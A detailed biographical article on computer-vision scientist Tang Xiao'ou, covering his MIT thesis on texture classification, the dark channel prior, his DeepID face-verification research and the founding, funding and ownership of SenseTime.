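# Tang Xiao'ou: scientist, teacher and founder of SenseTime

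## Who was Tang Xiao'ou, and how was he trained?

Tang Xiao'ou (24 January 1968 – 15 December 2023) was a Chinese computer scientist who worked on computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images and video. He was a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he founded the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab), and he also founded the AI company SenseTime. At the time of his death he directed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute.

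His name has two common spellings. SenseTime's English filings use Tang Xiao'ou, with the surname first and an apostrophe separating the syllables *xiao* and *ou*. His scientific papers use Xiaoou Tang.

Most of the dates below come from *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of the prospectus SenseTime issued in 2021 before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1968 | Birth in Anshan, Liaoning province |
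| July 1990 | Bachelor of Science, University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Hefei |
| October 1991 | Master of Science, University of Rochester |
| June 1996 | PhD, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| January 1998 | Start of his post in CUHK's Department of Information Engineering |
| 2001 | Founding of MMLab |
| 2005–2008 | Microsoft Research Asia |
| January 2009 | Associate director, Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology |
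| October 2014 | Start at SenseTime |
| August 2020 | Head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center |
| December 2021 | SenseTime's stock-exchange listing |
| December 2023 | Death, aged 55 |

A computer stores a black-and-white photograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. A program that identifies what the photograph shows usually works from features, a shorter list of numbers that differ between one kind of picture and another. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in texture classification, which means sorting images or parts of images by their surface pattern (sand, ice, cloth), mostly wrote the formulas for these features themselves. Deep learning, the approach behind Tang's later reputation, uses many-layered neural networks that learn features from data. His doctoral work was somewhere between the two, because he distrusted hand-written features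 and let a statistical procedure compute them instead, but the procedure used linear algebra and had no layers to train.

### Three degrees

The subject of Tang's first degree rests, for now, on secondary accounts. Short biographies usually say that he studied computer science at USTC, but the primary documents don't name a subject. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *Transform Texture Classification* (1996), lists only "B.S., University of Science and Technology of China (1990)". The prospectus gives no subject either, which is a little odd because the same chapter names the subjects that his co-founders Xu Li and Wang Xiaogang studied as undergraduates. A USTC record could settle the matter.

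Tang's doctorate is much better documented. MIT's catalogue entry for his thesis, *Transform texture classification*, lists the Department of Ocean Engineering, not computer science, and names W. Kenneth Stewart as the adviser. Tang was a student in MIT's joint programme with the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a marine research centre on the Massachusetts coast, where he worked in Stewart's group at the Deep Submergence Laboratory. He submitted the thesis on 28 May 1996. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work, and the cover of the official MIT/Woods Hole copy lists two Navy contract numbers.

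The first Woods Hole publication listed on the MBLWHOI Library's *Tang Xiaoou* page, which lists his work in the institution's archive, is a September 1993 report on sonar in shallow water by Stewart, Dezhang Chu and Tang. They used a computer model and a dockside test to study how much surface echoes and the vessel's motion would spoil the data. Tang moved to computer vision because sonar surveys and underwater cameras were producing more pictures than people could interpret, a problem he describes at the start of his thesis. His committee also included Eric Grimson of MIT's AI laboratory, whom he thanks for advice on vision.

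### How the thesis method works

The method takes in a patch of an image and puts out one label, in four steps.

The first step turns the patch into a matrix of texture statistics. Tang compared 11 families of existing methods and argued that most of them overlap, leaving three matrices worth keeping. A co-occurrence matrix counts how often a pixel of one gray level has a neighbour of another, at a fixed distance and direction. A run-length matrix counts unbroken runs of pixels at the same gray level, so five pixels in a row at level 4 add one to the entry for "level 4, length 5". Coarse textures give longer runs than fine ones. The third matrix is the Fourier spectrum, which describes the whole patch as a sum of waves and records how strong each wave is. It leaves out the phase, meaning where each wave starts, because the position of a patch within a larger texture is arbitrary. In Tang's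 test on eight noisy textures, features from the spectrum gave 96.4% accuracy on test patches, against 73.0% for features from the raw pixels, which keep the phase.

These matrices are too large to hand to a classifier. Earlier researchers had boiled them down with formulas of their own devising, such as the height of the main peak or the entropy. Tang objected that nobody could show that such a list captured most of the information, and that many of the formulas measured nearly the same thing. His second step was to apply principal component analysis directly to the matrix. This standard technique, which he calls the Karhunen-Loève transform, finds the combinations of entries that vary most from sample to sample. If each of *m* training samples is a list *x* of *n* numbers, and μ is their average, the technique needs the covariance matrix

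W = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and its eigenvectors, the directions along which the samples spread out. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give the features to keep.

The trouble is the size of W, which has *n* rows and *n* columns. Four run-length matrices from a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can hold 4,096 numbers, and the work of finding eigenvectors grows roughly with the cube of *n*. Tang's main technical contribution, Multi-level Dominant Eigenvector Estimation, gets round this by doing the job in pieces. His own example starts from a list of 1,000 numbers:

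- Done in one go, the analysis costs about 1,000³, or one billion units of work.
- Cut the list into 10 groups of 100 and analyse each group separately. That costs 10 × 100³, or 10 million units.
- Keep the 10 strongest features of each group, which makes a new list of 100, and analyse that list. This adds 100³, or 1 million.

The total is 11 million units, about 91 times less than a billion. If ten processors handle the ten groups at the same time, the wait is only as long as two small analyses, about 500 times shorter than the original. The abstract's "several orders of magnitude" is a generous description of the saving in this example. As long as the method keeps a tenth of the features, the final analysis alone takes a thousandth of the original computation, so two levels can't reduce the total by more than a factor of 1,000.

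Tang argues that the shortcut loses little of importance. Because it treats the groups separately, it misses links between a weak feature in one group and a strong feature in another. If two groups are unrelated, these links are close to zero. If two groups are closely related, their strong features are nearly the same, and strong and weak features within a single group are uncorrelated by construction, so the links are again small. For the cases in between, he has to assume that whatever the groups share is mostly signal, because noise in one rarely matches noise in the other. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it doesn't bound the error. His experiment is more persuasive. He split 420 numbers from the Fourier spectrum into seven groups of 60 and kept 20, 10 or only 5 features from each. Classification accuracy always stayed within half a percentage point of that of the full analysis.

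The third step ranks the surviving features. A feature that varies a lot does not necessarily separate one class from another, so Tang scored each by its Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two classes overlap. For a single feature with class means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, it is

β = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(v₁ + v₂) + ½ ln[(v₁ + v₂) / 2√(v₁v₂)].

The first term grows when the means are far apart, and the second grows when the spreads differ. With means of 0 and 4 and both variances equal to 1, β is 2. For two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, the error rate is then at most ½e⁻², or about 7%. Tang took the 30 features with the largest eigenvalues, ranked them by this score, and tried using the best one, the best two and so on up to all 30. The best number of features was usually between 10 and 20.

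He mostly chose a simple Gaussian classifier for the last step because he wanted the results to depend mainly on the features. This classifier compares a new patch with the average and spread of each class and picks the nearest class.

Tang's most striking result came from run-length statistics, which other texture researchers had dismissed. Conventional run-length features classified eight standard textures with accuracies in the upper 80s, in percent. Tang's features, taken from the same kind of matrix, classified the eight perfectly. When he combined all three matrices on a harder set of 16 textures, he classified 99.5% of the test patches correctly.

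### Ice, seafloor and plankton

The first real application was sidescan sonar, which builds a picture from the echoes of sound pulses. A Navy submarine had scanned the underside of the Arctic ice, and the task was to tell apart young ice, older smooth ice and older deformed ice. Tang and Stewart had already tried the approach on these images in *Texture Classification Using Wavelet packet and Fourier Transforms*, a 1995 conference paper. In the thesis, Tang classified 92.5% of the test patches correctly with Fourier features, compared with 85.3% at best with wavelet features, which were popular at the time, and 89.1% with a set of older hand-designed spectrum features.

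The method did better partly because it resisted noise, which is common in sonar images. Noise spreads fairly evenly over all frequencies, while a texture concentrates its energy in a few, so keeping only the strongest components removes most of the noise. When Tang added noise nearly as strong as the signal to eight photographic textures, test accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%.

In these tests, Tang cut each class into 225 windows that overlapped by half and trained on 60 of them, so some test windows may have shared pixels with training windows. The scores are therefore better evidence that the method could recognise other parts of the same survey than that it could handle a new one. Tang and Stewart (2000), in *Optical and Sonar Image Classification*, later used separate windows to sort sonar images of a mid-ocean ridge into sediment pond, ridge flank and central valley, and got 99.8%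 of the test samples right. But they acknowledge that these three terrains look quite different from one another, and the wavelet features also scored about 99%.

In his thesis abstract, Tang highlighted the plankton experiment. Plankton feed much of the ocean, and biologists at the time counted them by towing nets and examining the catch under microscopes, which could take months or years. Woods Hole researchers had built a Video Plankton Recorder, a towed camera with a strobe light that took 60 pictures a second. Software on board already cut out the objects that were in focus, and Tang worked on recognising them. He had 1,869 images of six groups, among them copepods of the genus *Calanus*, several forms of diatom, and swimming snails called pteropods. He used half the images for training and half for testing.

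Plankton bend, turn and hide behind one another, so Tang described each animal by the distribution of its body in the image, by its outline, and by granulometry, which measures how much of the picture consists of parts of each size. On test images, accuracy was 63.1% with the body measure alone, 78.0% with the better of two outline measures, and 86.4% with granulometry. He then used the same compression and ranking steps to merge all three into 19 features. For this task he replaced the Gaussian classifier with a small neural network called learning vector quantization. It holds a set of labelled reference points (200 here) and moves the nearest one towards each training example if their labels match, and away if they don't. This was not deep learning, because the network worked on features that he supplied.

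The network correctly classified 92.2% of the plankton images in the test half. The well-known figure of 95% (95.1% before rounding) covers all the images, including those it had trained on. Tang's claim that this is "comparable with what a trained biologist can accomplish" rests on his estimate of what a person achieves by quick inspection. A biologist supplied the correct labels, but the plankton chapter reports no trial in which a biologist sorted the same pictures against the clock or against the machine. The groups were also uneven in size, with two of the six making up about 70% of the images and only 42 pteropods in all.

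The experiment was still reasonable for 1996. It used real, noisy images in which the organisms were partly hidden, while much earlier work on shape recognition had used clean outlines of scissors and aeroplanes. But the recogniser had not yet run at sea. Tang lists integrating it with the camera system as future work, along with distinguishing the many similar species that biologists still wanted to tell apart.

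### From Woods Hole to Hong Kong

The prospectus lists nothing between Tang's PhD in June 1996 and his CUHK post in January 1998. He may well have stayed on at Woods Hole. The best evidence is his Woods Hole technical report of June 1997, *Dominant Run-Length Method For Image Classification*, which gives his address as the institution's Department of Applied Ocean Physics and Engineering. The Navy funded the report under one of the two contracts that had supported his thesis.

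The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The report covers the same material as the thesis chapter on run lengths, and its serial number, 97-07, directly follows that of the official thesis copy, 97-06. Woods Hole could have issued the two together, using his address from when he was a student. The documents don't give his job title, and where he was in the second half of 1997 is unknown.

Tang continued his doctoral research for at least two years after moving to Hong Kong. His *Texture information in run-length matrices*, which lists a CUHK address, appeared in a journal in November 1998 and uses the eigenvector method from his thesis. The sonar paper of 2000 uses the same method, and in it Tang and Stewart acknowledge both a Hong Kong research grant and the US Office of Naval Research.

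The link to face recognition is more speculative. Tang's thesis and early Hong Kong papers are about textures, but the end of the thesis names faces, printed characters and medical images as further uses for his method, so he had the subject in mind by 1996. His later turn to deep learning may reflect the same preference for features computed from data over features written by hand, though this is an inference from the pattern of his work.

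## What research did he lead in Hong Kong and at Microsoft?

Tang joined CUHK's Department of Information Engineering in January 1998 and founded MMLab there in 2001. ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning and vision conferences, lists 183 of his papers. Two of the earliest three, all from 2003, are about faces. He wrote both with Wang Xiaogang, then a student, one on matching photographs with sketches and the other on "subspace analysis".

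The subspace paper is closer to Tang's later work. Subspace methods compress face images using principal component analysis and related techniques, which Tang had used in his thesis. They are meant to keep the differences between people while suppressing differences between photographs of the same person, such as lighting, pose and age. Tang was still working on this problem in 2014, when he and his students cited the 2003 paper as an early attempt at what their neural networks were doing.

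### Microsoft Research Asia, 2005–2008

From 2005 to 2008 Tang managed the Visual Computing Group at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Much of his published work from these years concerned ordinary people's photographs and videos. With Microsoft researchers such as Jian Sun and Heung-Yeung Shum, he wrote papers on steadying shaky video, arranging snapshots into a collage, cutting a person out of the background and finding the most prominent object in a picture. Other papers covered detecting doctored photographs and, in 2008, cats' heads.

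About 70 of the 183 papers in ML Anthology appeared in these four years, but not all of them came from Microsoft. According to *Google DeepMind director Cao Liangliang makes a boomerang return to Hong Kong* (Huang, 2026), Cao was at MMLab, Tang's Hong Kong laboratory, until 2006. He and Tang published together in 2005 and 2006, so Tang evidently kept working with the laboratory.

Patent Leaderboard's *Xiaoou Tang* page, a compiled list, credits him with 62 patents, 40 of them Microsoft's. The earliest are on topics similar to those of the papers: face search, picture collages, doctored images and clickable links in video. The patent dates don't reliably show when he did the work. He published one method for detecting doctored images in 2005, but the patent with the same title dates from March 2009, after he had left Microsoft.

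Back in Hong Kong, Tang was a professor and associate dean for research in the engineering faculty, according to his CUHK staff page, *TANG Xiaoou, Sean*. He also held his post in Shenzhen, and three of his 2014 face recognition papers list both addresses.

### The dark channel prior

Tang's best-known work from before deep learning is a method for removing haze from a single photograph. He developed it with Jian Sun, who worked at Microsoft, and He Kaiming, a doctoral student at MMLab. They presented it in *Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior* at the 2009 CVPR, one of the two leading computer-vision conferences along with ICCV. The paper won the conference's Best Paper Award, and SenseTime says in its prospectus that this was the first for Asia.

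Haze weakens the light coming from a scene and adds a veil of scattered daylight. The standard equation for this is

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

Here I is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness without haze, and A is the brightness of the scattered light. The transmission, t, is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, from 1 in clear air to 0 in impenetrable haze. A single photograph gives only I, which leaves too many unknowns. Earlier researchers had often dealt with this by taking several pictures of the same scene or using a 3D model of it.

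The researchers based their solution on the observation that, in clear outdoor photographs, almost any small patch without sky contains a pixel that is very dark in at least one of the three colour channels. The cause may be a shadow, a dark object or a strong colour (a green leaf reflects little blue). They called the lowest value in the patch its dark channel. In the 5,000 haze-free images they checked, about 75% of the dark-channel values were zero and 90% were below 25 out of 255.

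If the darkest value in a clear patch is about zero, nearly all the brightness at that point in a hazy photograph must come from the haze. Dividing the equation by A and taking the minimum over the patch therefore removes the term with J and leaves

t = 1 − min(I/A)

where the minimum covers every pixel and colour channel in a patch of 15 by 15 pixels.

For example, suppose A is 200 in all three channels and the darkest value in the patch is 120. Then t = 1 − 120/200 = 0.4. If the pixel at the centre has a red value of 160, the first equation gives J = (160 − 200)/0.4 + 200 = 100. Green and blue values of 150 and 140 become 75 and 50 in the same way, so a washed-out grey turns brown. In practice, Tang and his colleagues multiplied the minimum by 0.95, because a distant view with no haze looks unnatural. That makes t 0.43 and gives the restored pixel red, green and blue values of 107, 84 and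 60.

The raw map of t is blocky because one patch can include both a near object and a far one, so a further step fits the map to the edges in the picture. Analysts of satellite images had already used a similar idea, subtracting the value of the darkest object from the whole image, but that only works if the haze is uniform. By working patch by patch, He and colleagues could handle haze that thickens with distance, and they also got a rough depth map.

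The method fails when its assumption is wrong. White marble with no shadow on it looks like haze, so the program removes too much. Uneven sunlight also causes errors, because A then varies across the picture. Still, this simple rule has lasted well. Liang, Zhu and Ngo (2021) ran it at several image sizes and merged the results in *Pyramid Fusion Dark Channel Prior for Single Image Dehazing*, and they matched or beat leading deep-learning methods on a standard test.

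### The turn to deep learning

Wang Xiaogang and Xue Tianfan, another former student, both date Tang's commitment to deep learning to 2012. In a tribute published by CUHK in 2024, Wang recalls that Tang foresaw its potential in 2012 and directed the group to switch to it. Tang's publication list roughly fits that date. His first CVPR paper with "deep learning" in its title, on dividing a face into its parts, appeared in 2012, so work on it probably began in 2011. Five more papers on deep models followed at CVPR and ICCV in 2013.

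CUHK also claims that MMLab had 14 deep-learning papers at these two conferences from 2011 to 2013, nearly half the world's total. Tang's name is on only six papers whose titles clearly indicate deep learning, none of them from 2011. The figure of 14 is unconfirmed but still plausible, because other members of the laboratory could have published without him and some deep-learning papers may not mention the method in their titles. The worldwide share depends heavily on which papers are counted.

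By 2014, Facebook's researchers had trained a nine-layer network on millions of photographs (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, *DeepFace*, 2014), so Xue's recollection that industry in other countries did not recognise the importance of deep learning until 2015 is wrong.

### GaussianFace

DeepFace and Tang's systems competed at face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The usual test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 public figures. Researchers reported their systems' accuracy on 6,000 fixed pairs, half of them matching, so random guessing would score about 50%.

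Lu and Tang (2014) were the first to claim to beat people on this test, in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. They did not use a deep network, and they criticised such networks for making researchers fix the number of layers and units in advance. Their method first cuts each face into small overlapping patches and describes every patch with local binary patterns, a hand-written formula that records which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. Tang had objected to hand-written features in his thesis, but here he used a statistical model to rework them.

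That model is a Gaussian process, which judges a new case by its similarity to known ones. Each case here is a pair of faces, labelled as a match or a mismatch. The model gives every pair a position *z* in a smaller space, and the main part of its similarity formula is

k(zᵢ, zⱼ) = θ₀ exp(−½ Σ θₘ(zᵢₘ − zⱼₘ)²)

so similarity falls as two positions move apart. Training adjusts the weights θ and the positions so that matches lie near other matches and mismatches near other mismatches. An extra term makes the model for LFW share information with models of other face collections. Lu and Tang used the result twice, first to produce better features from the patches and then to decide whether the faces matched.

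They drew 40,000 pairs from each of four outside collections: studio photographs, a set showing people of different ages, and two sets from the web. Accuracy with the feature-producing half alone rose from 89.33% without outside data to 97.79% with all four collections, and the full system reached 98.52%. The system was slow to train and used a lot of memory.

### The DeepID series

In *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained deep networks to name the person in a photograph, out of about 8,700 celebrities, which is a harder task than the LFW test. They then discarded the layer that gives the name and kept the 160 numbers in the layer below it, which they called DeepID. Because so few numbers have to separate thousands of people, the network has to learn features that distinguish faces in general, and these also work for people who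 weren't in the training photographs.

Each network processed one patch of the face. The final system used 100 patches and their mirror images, which produced 32,000 numbers per face. Principal component analysis reduced these to 150. A simpler statistical model then compared the probability of getting two such lists of numbers from one person with the probability of getting them from two different people.

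The training set, CelebFaces+, held 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, none of whom appear in LFW. Adapting the last stage to LFW raised accuracy from 97.20% to 97.45%. In a smaller experiment, accuracy rose by about two percentage points each time the number of people in the training set doubled, from 136 up to 4,349.

Learning to name people pushes different faces apart, but it does less to pull together photographs of the same face. In the next version, DeepID2, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, therefore added a penalty for pairs. If *d* is the distance between the features of two photographs, the penalty is

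- ½d² if they show the same person
- ½ max(0, m − d)² if they show different people.

With the margin *m* set at 2, two photographs at distance 3 receive a penalty of 4.5 if they show the same person and no penalty if they show different people. In a test with a single network and a plain distance comparison, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 86.43% to 94.95%. Nearly all of the gain came from the penalty for photographs of the same person, which alone raised accuracy to 94.43%. The full system combined many image patches and scored 99.15%.

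*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) introduced DeepID2+, which used larger networks and applied both training signals at every convolutional layer instead of only near the top. It reached 99.47% accuracy in December 2014. Accuracy was still 99.12% when every feature was reduced to "on" or "off". Such codes take up little space, which helps when searching large collections.

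| Who or what did the test | Outside training data | LFW accuracy | Errors per 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | About 7.4 million images | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID | 202,599 images | 97.45% | 153 |
| People, cropped faces | – | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace | 160,000 pairs | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 | About 200,000 images | 99.15% | 51 |
| People, whole photographs | – | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+, main networks | About 290,000 images | 99.47% | 32 |

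### What "better than humans" meant

GaussianFace made about 40% fewer mistakes than people did when both saw only the face. The result was real but less secure than it sounds, because the lead over people was 0.99 percentage points and Sun and colleagues list GaussianFace's score with an uncertainty of 0.66 points. When people saw the whole photograph, with hair, neck and background, they made 48 errors, a little over half as many as GaussianFace. DeepID2+ was the first of Tang's systems to make fewer errors than that.

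Lu and Tang wrote that surpassing people "may only be symbolically significant", partly because the people in the test were judging strangers. Humans are much better at recognizing faces they know. The photographs in LFW were also unusual. Taigman and colleagues note that about 75% are of men and that professionals took most of them.

A bigger limitation is that verification is easier than picking someone out of a crowd or a database. Sun and colleagues also tested DeepID2+ on identifying people who might not be in the database. With false alarms held to 1%, the system named the right person 80.7% of the time, compared with its score of 99.47% on pairs. None of the LFW scores shows that a computer was better than people at recognising faces in general.

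LFW soon became too easy to separate good systems from one another. In November 2014, *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014) still described it as the hardest face dataset, while noting that the best accuracy had risen from 95% to 99% in a year. A month later DeepID2+ was down to 32 errors, and about three of those disappeared once Sun and colleagues corrected wrong labels in the test. Researchers now treat LFW as solved, though still useful as a basic check.

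### Facebook's data and the rented processors

Wang remembers the contest with Facebook as very unequal. In CUHK's version of his account, Facebook had samples from 7.5 million people and the Hong Kong team had only 200,000 samples. The Hong Kong figure matches the size of CelebFaces+. The Facebook figure is almost certainly a count of images, not people, because Taigman and colleagues used 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people and 30 photographs each of another 100,000 people, about 7.4 million in total.

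So Facebook had roughly 37 times as many images. But its main network learned to tell 4,030 people apart, while the DeepID networks learned from about 8,700. The DeepID experiments suggest that the number of people matters a great deal, and at least on that measure, Tang's team was less far behind than Wang's recollection implies.

Wang also says that Tang rented hundreds of ordinary processors because graphics processors (GPUs), now the standard hardware for deep learning, were not yet popular. The papers neither confirm nor rule this out. Sun and colleagues timed the finished DeepID2 networks on a GPU in June 2014, at 35 milliseconds per face, but don't say what hardware they trained them on. Lu and Tang mention a GPU version of part of their GaussianFace method as future work, so the rented processors may have been for that project. Huawei helped to pay for the research, according to both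 the GaussianFace paper and the first DeepID paper. The face-recognition results of 2014 became the starting point for SenseTime.

### Students and teaching

CUHK credits Tang with training more than 100 students. The famous ones had different kinds of ties to him, though articles about him tend to call them all his students.

| Person | Tie to Tang |
|---|---|
| Wang Xiaogang | Began a master's in Tang's department in 2001; went to MIT for his PhD on Tang's recommendation; taught at CUHK from 2009 |
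| Lin Dahua | One of Tang's mentees, according to CUHK, which doesn't name a degree; published with him from 2005 |
| He Kaiming | PhD student at MMLab; published with him from 2009 |
| Xue Tianfan | Began a master's in Tang's department in 2009 and took his multimedia course; PhD at MIT; has taught at CUHK since 2022 |
| Cao Liangliang | Master's from MMLab in 2005; research assistant there until 2006 |

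Tang found some of them at USTC, his old university. Huang reports that Tang met Cao there on a recruiting trip in 2003. Wang had also studied there.

Lin gives the most specific account of how Tang taught. As a beginner, Lin filled his papers with formulas because he thought they made the work look more advanced, and Tang kept taking them out. Tang told him that the core of any really good work can be explained in two sentences that give the main idea and how it solves the problem. The dark channel prior can easily be explained that way. GaussianFace was apparently an exception to Tang's advice, since it has 20 numbered equations.

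Xue says of Tang, "He was our collaborator, not our supervisor." Tang played tennis and basketball with his students, bought them pizza, and encouraged them to explore on their own. But Wang remembers him setting the direction in 2012 and holding the team to its goal when others might have given up. The two accounts are compatible if Tang chose the field and left the details to his students. However, they come from a memorial article and from people who did well under him, and Wang and Lin were also his business partners. They are therefore limited evidence of what an average student experienced.

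### Academic honours

Tang became a Fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering society, in 2009. That year he also shared the CVPR award and was a program chair of ICCV, jointly responsible for choosing its papers. According to CUHK, the GPU Technology Conference recognised MMLab as one of ten AI pioneers in 2016.

Biographies often describe him as editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. His CUHK staff page lists him only as an associate editor of that journal and of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. But the page probably dates from around 2009, since it uses the present tense for his role as a program chair of ICCV 2009, and he could have become editor-in-chief later.

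## How was SenseTime founded, and what was Tang's part in it?

The parent company, SenseTime Group Inc., was set up in the Cayman Islands on 15 October 2014, a few months after the DeepID2 face-verification result. Subsidiaries followed in Hong Kong on 30 October and in Beijing on 14 November. According to SenseTime's *History and Corporate Structure*, another chapter of the 2021 prospectus, a share transfer on 12 February 2015 made a company called Amind the only shareholder. SenseTime's *Definitions* (2021) confirms that Tang owned all of Amind, so for a time he owned the whole business. The history chapter doesn't name who held the shares before him.

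The first outside investors signed an agreement on 26 May 2015 and paid US$11 million for about 5% of the company. One of the earliest was IDG Capital, a venture-capital firm, according to *SenseTime parlays academic bona fides in facial recognition, image processing*, a 2021 South China Morning Post article based on an interview with Wang Xiaogang.

Wang told CUHK that Tang dreamed of taking AI research into industry, and that the face-recognition results of 2014 persuaded him that the opportunity had come. Lin Dahua says Tang believed that the laboratory's technology couldn't reach its full value inside a university, because developing and selling products required a company.

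Tang also put his own money into SenseTime, though CUHK gives no amount. Wang recalls that the company once had only enough cash for another week, which the financial director could hardly believe, and that Tang found a way to keep it going. Wang doesn't say when this happened. It could have been in 2016, because funding records show that the first investors made their last payment on 3 December 2015 and SenseTime didn't sign its next funding agreement until 3 October 2016. It could equally have been before the first investment. Wang officially joined SenseTime in October 2016, so he may have heard some of this from Tang or others.

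SenseTime's Chinese name, Shang-Tang, combines the character for the ancient Shang dynasty with Tang's surname. The company credits Tang with its mission, which The Standard (2023) translates as "insist on originality and let AI lead human progress".

Wang dates the laboratory's switch to deep learning to 2012, so one popular story about his partnership with Tang is probably wrong. In the South China Morning Post's version, Tang showed him in 2001 how deep neural networks could repaint a photograph in the style of Monet or van Gogh. Wang may be remembering an early form of the work on photographs and sketches that he and Tang published in 2003.

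### Founder and co-founders

Every account names Tang as a founder of SenseTime, but they differ on who founded it with him. SenseTime's *Directors and Senior Management* lists Tang as founder and four other people as co-founders. CUHK's tribute says Tang, Wang and Lin founded the company in October 2014. Another CUHK page, *SenseTime*, says only that Tang "and his team" founded it.

| Person | Title in the prospectus | Joined | Previous or parallel work |
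|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou | Founder | October 2014 | Professor at CUHK |
| Xu Bing | Co-founder | October 2014 | Doctoral student at MMLab |
| Yang Fan | Co-founder | December 2014 | Engineer at Microsoft in China |
| Xu Li | Co-founder | March 2015 | Researcher at Lenovo, earlier a postdoctoral fellow at CUHK |
| Wang Xiaogang | Co-founder | October 2016 | Professor at CUHK |
| Lin Dahua | Not among the directors or senior managers | – | Professor at CUHK |

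The joining dates show that "co-founder" is partly an honorary title. Only Xu Bing joined in the same month as Tang, and Wang joined two years later. But these dates probably record formal appointments. Wang helped lead the face-recognition research that the company grew out of, so calling him a latecomer would be misleading.

CUHK's shorter list includes only its own professors and leaves out the people who ran the business. Lin may well have helped at the start, but his formal position, if he had one, is unconfirmed. Tang's claim is much stronger than anyone else's, since he was there from the first month and owned all the shares four months later.

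### Tang's role and Xu Li's

At the time of SenseTime's listing, Xu Li was its chairman and chief executive, responsible for strategy, business development and daily operations. He had been a director since December 2015. Tang's job was to design the research strategy and build partnerships with universities. He became a director only on 23 August 2021, four months before the listing, although some articles call him the chairman.

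Tang's influence came from owning the shares, so the late date of his appointment is a poor measure of it. The most likely reason for the appointment is a stock-exchange rule. SenseTime was about to give its leaders shares with extra votes. SenseTime's *Share Capital* lists leaving the board as one of the events that can end those votes, so Tang needed a seat. Yang Fan, a co-founder who wasn't on the board, received no such shares. SenseTime doesn't give a reason for Tang's appointment, so this is an inference.

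The company also disclosed that Tang and Wang were brothers-in-law. This mattered because they were two of the four executive directors and together had nearly 73% of the votes at ordinary shareholder meetings. As safeguards, three of the eight directors were independent, and Tang and his associates could not vote as shareholders on deals in which they had a material interest.

### Products and money

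SenseTime soon expanded beyond face recognition. In 2016 it launched SenseME and SenseMARS, which provide image effects and augmented reality on phones, and began research on self-driving cars. In 2017 Honda became a research partner, and SenseTime started developing SenseFoundry, its city management software, whose uses include monitoring crowds and traffic. By the time of the prospectus, the phone software had reached more than 450 million handsets, and 11 cities of over 10 million people had used SenseFoundry. SenseTime had also designed an AI chip and begun building a large computing centre in Shanghai.

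The company describes itself as Asia's largest AI software business by revenue in 2020, based on a ranking by Frost & Sullivan, a market-research firm that SenseTime hired to write an industry report. Surveillance's share of the revenue is less clear. The South China Morning Post repeats a figure of about 30% from local media. Wang told the newspaper that surveillance was not a business focus, but he declined to give a breakdown.

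SenseTime sold shares to private investors in twelve rounds before the listing. These seven show how the price rose:

| Round | First agreement | Money raised (US$ million) | Price per share (US$) | Implied valuation (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | May 2015 | 11 | 0.020 | 206 |
| B-1 | October 2016 | 60 | 0.100 | 1,109 |
| B-2 | December 2016 | 335 | 0.115 | 1,614 |
| C-1 | April 2018 | 73 | 0.121 | 1,802 |
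| C++ | September 2018 | 654 | 0.284 | 6,299 |
| D | July 2020 | 1,600 | 0.354 | 10,099 |
| D+ | September 2020 | 703 | 0.409 | 13,012 |

SenseTime's twelve funding rounds raised about US$5.2 billion in total, twice the US$2.6 billion that the South China Morning Post reported from Crunchbase, a business database. The largest outside shareholder was the Japanese group SoftBank, whose fund held 14.88% just before the listing. Others included the American firm Silver Lake and investment companies controlled by the Chinese central government and the city of Shanghai.

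SenseTime calculated each valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, so the last was US$0.4094 × 31,782 million, or about US$13 billion. The valuation rose 63-fold from the first round to the last, but the share price rose only about 20-fold because the number of shares roughly tripled. The investors could also redeem their shares if SenseTime failed to list by a deadline, so the price they paid overstates the value of shares without that right, such as Tang's.

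### How Tang kept control

Issuing so many shares cut Tang's holding from the whole company to about a quarter. He kept control through weighted voting rights. From the listing onwards, each Class A share had ten votes and each Class B share had one. Only Tang, Xu Li, Wang and Xu Bing held Class A shares, and the public bought Class B.

Tang controlled 6,906 million Class A shares and 1,892 million Class B shares, and the company had 33,282 million shares in total. His percentages follow from these numbers:

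- His share of the capital was (6,906 + 1,892) / 33,282, or 26.43%.
- His Class A shares gave him 69,061 million votes and his Class B shares another 1,892 million. Out of 101,041 million votes in total, that was 70.22%.

These figures exclude the 225 million extra shares that the banks had the option to make SenseTime issue. Issuing them would have reduced Tang's share of the votes to 70.07%.

The 26.43% overstates Tang's own holding in SenseTime, which was 20.75%. SenseTime's *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders* explains that the Class B shares were in seven partnerships. Tang controlled these through Amind, but the limited partners, who are the investors, were all outsiders. According to SenseTime's *Statutory and General Information* (2021), four of the partnerships bought new shares in the D and D+ rounds. At the prices of those rounds, they spent about US$268 million. This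 arrangement let SenseTime take money from outside investors while Tang kept the votes.

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|
| Tang, own shares | 20.75% | 68.35% |
| Tang, through partnerships | 5.68% | 1.87% |
| Xu Li | 2.56% | 3.39% |
| Wang Xiaogang | 1.61% | 2.60% |
| Xu Bing | 1.07% | 1.28% |
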